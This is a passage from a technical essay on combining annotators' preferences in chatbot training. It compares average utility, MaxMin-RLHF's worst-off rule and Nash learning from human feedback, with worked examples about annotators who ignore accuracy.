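| Weights as given | P (0.90 to 0.80) | Q (70% to 30%) | Q (0.80 to 0) |
| People who ignore accuracy score every answer 1 point higher | P (1.60 to 1.50) | Q (70% to 30%) | P (1.00 to 0.80) |
| People who check accuracy have smaller weights, (0.95, 0.32), and choose more consistently | Q (0.64 to 0.28) | Q (70% to 30%) | Q (0.25 to 0) |
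| Zeros replaced by 3 | P (3.00 to 0.80) | P (100% to 0%) | P (3.00 to 0.80) |

Both the average and the worst-off rule depend on the size of each person's unit of utility, and the worst-off rule also depends on where each person's zero lies. A developer can fix the unit by assumption, for example by treating tidy formatting as equally valuable to everyone, as in the first row. Economists make a similar assumption when they add up people's willingness to pay, treating a dollar as worth the same to everyone.

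An answer that is both correct and tidy would beat P and Q under all three rules. The choice of rule matters when the chatbot has to give up some of one attribute to get more of the other.

### The case for the average

Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility because other rules may not give a definite result. Adding a constant $c_u$ to every score of group $u$ changes none of the group's predicted choices. It raises the average by the same amount for every answer, so the average still ranks the answers in the same order. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores (plus a constant) have this property. They add that weighting some people more than others would need a strong justification, which leaves the plain average. The second row of the table shows what goes wrong with the worst-off rule.

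The proof solves the problem of the zero but not of the unit. It assumes that everyone's choices follow the same curve, which puts scores estimated from those choices on a common scale. If some annotators choose more consistently without caring more, as in the third row, the average is still well defined but exaggerates how much those annotators care.

An advantage of the average is that a minority who give an attribute a large weight can still decide the outcome when most annotators are truly indifferent to it and would lose little by having more of it. For the same reason, the average can also let one faction win. Shirali and colleagues took a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car, and estimated scores for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average put "not at all likely" first, which was the favourite of the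 Republicans, who made up only 45% of the sample. The top answer under the Borda count was milder and was no group's favourite.

### Protecting the worst-off group

The average takes no account of how utility is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer may prefer the first. Chakraborty and colleagues built their method, MaxMin-RLHF, on the most protective version of this idea. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, it trains the chatbot to maximise

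$$\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_q(y)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot's distribution over answers and $r_q$ is the reward model of group $q$. The group's size does not appear in the formula, so a group of 2% has the same protection as one of 98%.

The worst-off rule can protect people who depend on an attribute that almost everyone else ignores. Suppose 2% of users have a nut allergy, and a recipe with unlabelled nuts gives them a utility of −10. If the other 98% like its taste 0.3 points more than that of a safe recipe, the dangerous recipe has the higher average (0.29 gained, 0.20 lost), but the worst-off rule excludes it.

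In the worked example, the rule has the opposite effect. For an answer with accuracy $a$ and formatting $f$, the people who ignore accuracy get $f$ and those who check it get $f+3a$. The lower of the two is

$$f+\min(0,\,3a).$$

Accuracy counts in full until $a$ reaches zero, then stops counting. People who ignore an attribute gain nothing when it improves, so if they are the worst-off group, the attribute loses all its weight. This threshold depends on where zero is set for each group's scores. If the people who ignore accuracy score every answer 1 point higher, accuracy counts until $a$ reaches one third.

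A chatbot can vary its answers, so the best policy for the worst-off group may be a mixture of them. With that extra point, always giving P leaves the worst-off group at 1.00, and always giving Q leaves it at 0.80. Giving P a third of the time and Q the rest leaves both groups at 1.53.

A class that ignores every attribute, like the one in the coastal surveys, scores all answers at 0, so the worst-off rule can't distinguish between chatbots that give every other group at least 0. The rule would also give a class that the algorithm formed from careless votes as much weight as a real one. It therefore suits cases where the developer knows the groups and zero has a meaning, such as the point below which an answer harms someone.

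### Nash learning from human feedback

A majority vote may fail to produce a winner. Suppose three equally large groups each look at one attribute and ignore the other two.

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 2 |

R beats S by two groups to one, S beats T by two to one, and T beats R by two to one. Every annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. A reward model has to contradict at least one of these majorities, because it gives each answer a single score.

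Nash learning from human feedback avoids the single score. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, in which a chatbot wins if annotators prefer its answer, and looks for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For R, S and T, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. In practice, developers approximate it by training the chatbot against versions of itself, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a fixed set of answers, exact copies of an answer do not distort the result, which is an advantage over the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can distort it.

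Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much average utility such rules can lose. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could reach divided by the average utility of the policy the rule selects, in the worst population that fits the votes. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is the scale. Halpern and colleagues summarise the bounds for large $\eta$:

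| Rule | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model, a free score for each answer, no drift penalty | at least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ |
| Nash learning | at most about $\eta/2$ |
| Any rule that sees one anonymous comparison per person | at least about $\eta/2$ |

An example in which most people ignore accuracy makes the last row plausible. Let $\eta$ be 10, and suppose that only one of 100 answers is correct. One per cent of people check for accuracy, and give the correct answer a utility of 1 and the others 0. The remaining 99% give the correct answer 0 and each of the others 0.002, perhaps for their formatting. The votes on every pair of answers then split almost exactly evenly, so nobody can tell from them which answer is correct. A random pick has an average utility of 0.0021, while the correct answer has 0.01, nearly five times as much.

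Nash learning thus has the best possible guarantee for anonymous votes, but we can infer little about a particular population from a guarantee about the worst one. Q beats P with 51% of the votes, so without a drift penalty Nash learning would choose Q every time, as the pooled model does. This loses only 11% of average utility. The loss could be larger if people chose without error, because the 70% who ignore accuracy would then give the tidier answer a majority in every comparison, however wrong it was. Accuracy would matter only between equally tidy answers. Keeping only the majority's label for each comparison, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice, has nearly the same effect.

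Nash learning is most attractive when groups attend to different attributes and all of them are matters of taste, because the mixture then gives each group some of what it wants. But if one attribute is accuracy, the mixture produces answer T, the least accurate of the three, a third of the time.

### Who is recruited, and how much each annotator counts

The share of annotators who check accuracy determines which answer wins, and the share required differs widely between rules. For P and Q, the calculations give these thresholds:

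| Rule | Share who must check accuracy for P to win |
|---|---|
| Average utility | 27% |
| Votes on this pair, including random errors | 32% |
| Pooled reward model | 41% |
| Majority, if everyone votes for the answer they score higher | 50% |
| Worst-off group | 100% |

A developer who raised the share from 30% to 45% by recruiting more experts would reverse the pooled model's ranking, even though no annotator had changed their mind. No rule for combining the groups can recover an attribute that nobody in the sample attended to. If no annotator can judge an answer on tax law, for example, the estimated weight on legal accuracy will be close to zero, and every rule will rank the tidy answer first.

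Bansak and colleagues advise survey researchers to match their respondents and hypothetical candidates to the election they are studying. For a chatbot, this would mean using annotators who resemble its users and comparisons that resemble its real answers. But representative annotators may be unable to check what users rely on, and experts who can may not share users' tastes in tone and length. A developer could use experts to estimate the weight on accuracy and a representative sample to estimate the other weights, provided both groups judge at least one attribute in common so that their scales can be compared.

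Groups with equal numbers of annotators do not have equal influence either. In the pooled model, each person who checks accuracy counts only about half as much as one who ignores it. Differences in speed can make the imbalance worse. If checking made a comparison take five times as long and everyone worked the same hours, the 30% who check would supply only 8% of the comparisons. Giving each annotator the same total weight would correct for speed, if the data include who made each comparison, but decisive choices would still count for less.

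Training can then enlarge a small advantage. The pooled model scores Q 0.20 points above P. If the starting chatbot gives the two answers equally often and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, the trained chatbot gives Q 88% of the time, although Q won only 51% of the votes. Halpern and colleagues list ways to preserve more of the disagreement, such as training several chatbots, showing users more than one answer, or letting them choose. These methods work well for differences in taste, but a user who cannot tell that Q is wrong gains little from seeing it beside P.

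### Whether a zero should count as a vote

The argument for correcting zeros is that annotators stand in for users. An annotator who skips a fact check saves a few minutes and isn't harmed if the answer is wrong, whereas a user may file an incorrect tax return. The zero then measures the annotator's effort and is little evidence of what people want from the chatbot. Correcting only some of the zeros can still matter, because a majority of the population prefers P if 29% of those who ignored accuracy really value it at 3.

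The argument against correcting zero weights is that some people really do not care about the attribute. Someone who asks for a limerick about a battle may not mind a wrong date, and a chatbot trained on corrected weights might spoil the rhyme to get the date right. Correction also gives the developer a great deal of power to decide which zeros are mistakes and which are reasonable, like a voter's indifference to a candidate's handedness. A developer who corrects zeros on accuracy but accepts them on humour is applying a view about what ought to matter, so the result no longer reflects only what annotators chose.

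Leaving the non-checkers out when estimating the weight on accuracy has the same effect as giving them the checkers' weight of 3, so it does not avoid the decision. That weight is probably too high for them, since people who value accuracy most have the most reason to check it.

Either mistake can lead a developer to choose the worse answer. Suppose one answer is a unit more accurate and the other is two units tidier. If the zeros are real, the average utilities are 0.9 and 2, so a developer who corrects them chooses the more accurate answer and loses 1.1 points. If the zeros come from a failure to check, the utilities are 3 and 2, so a developer who leaves them alone chooses the tidier answer and loses 1 point.

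The developer doesn't have to treat all the zeros alike. If a fraction $p$ of the people who ignored accuracy would value it at 3, the population's average weight on accuracy is $0.9+2.1p$. When $p$ is one half, this is 1.95, so the two answers are almost equally good. The follow-up questions from the previous section could give a rough estimate of $p$, which should differ between kinds of request. For tax advice, where users depend on facts they cannot check, a developer has good reason to treat a zero as missing information unless there is evidence of indifference. For a limerick, it is more reasonable to treat a zero as the annotator's actual preference.
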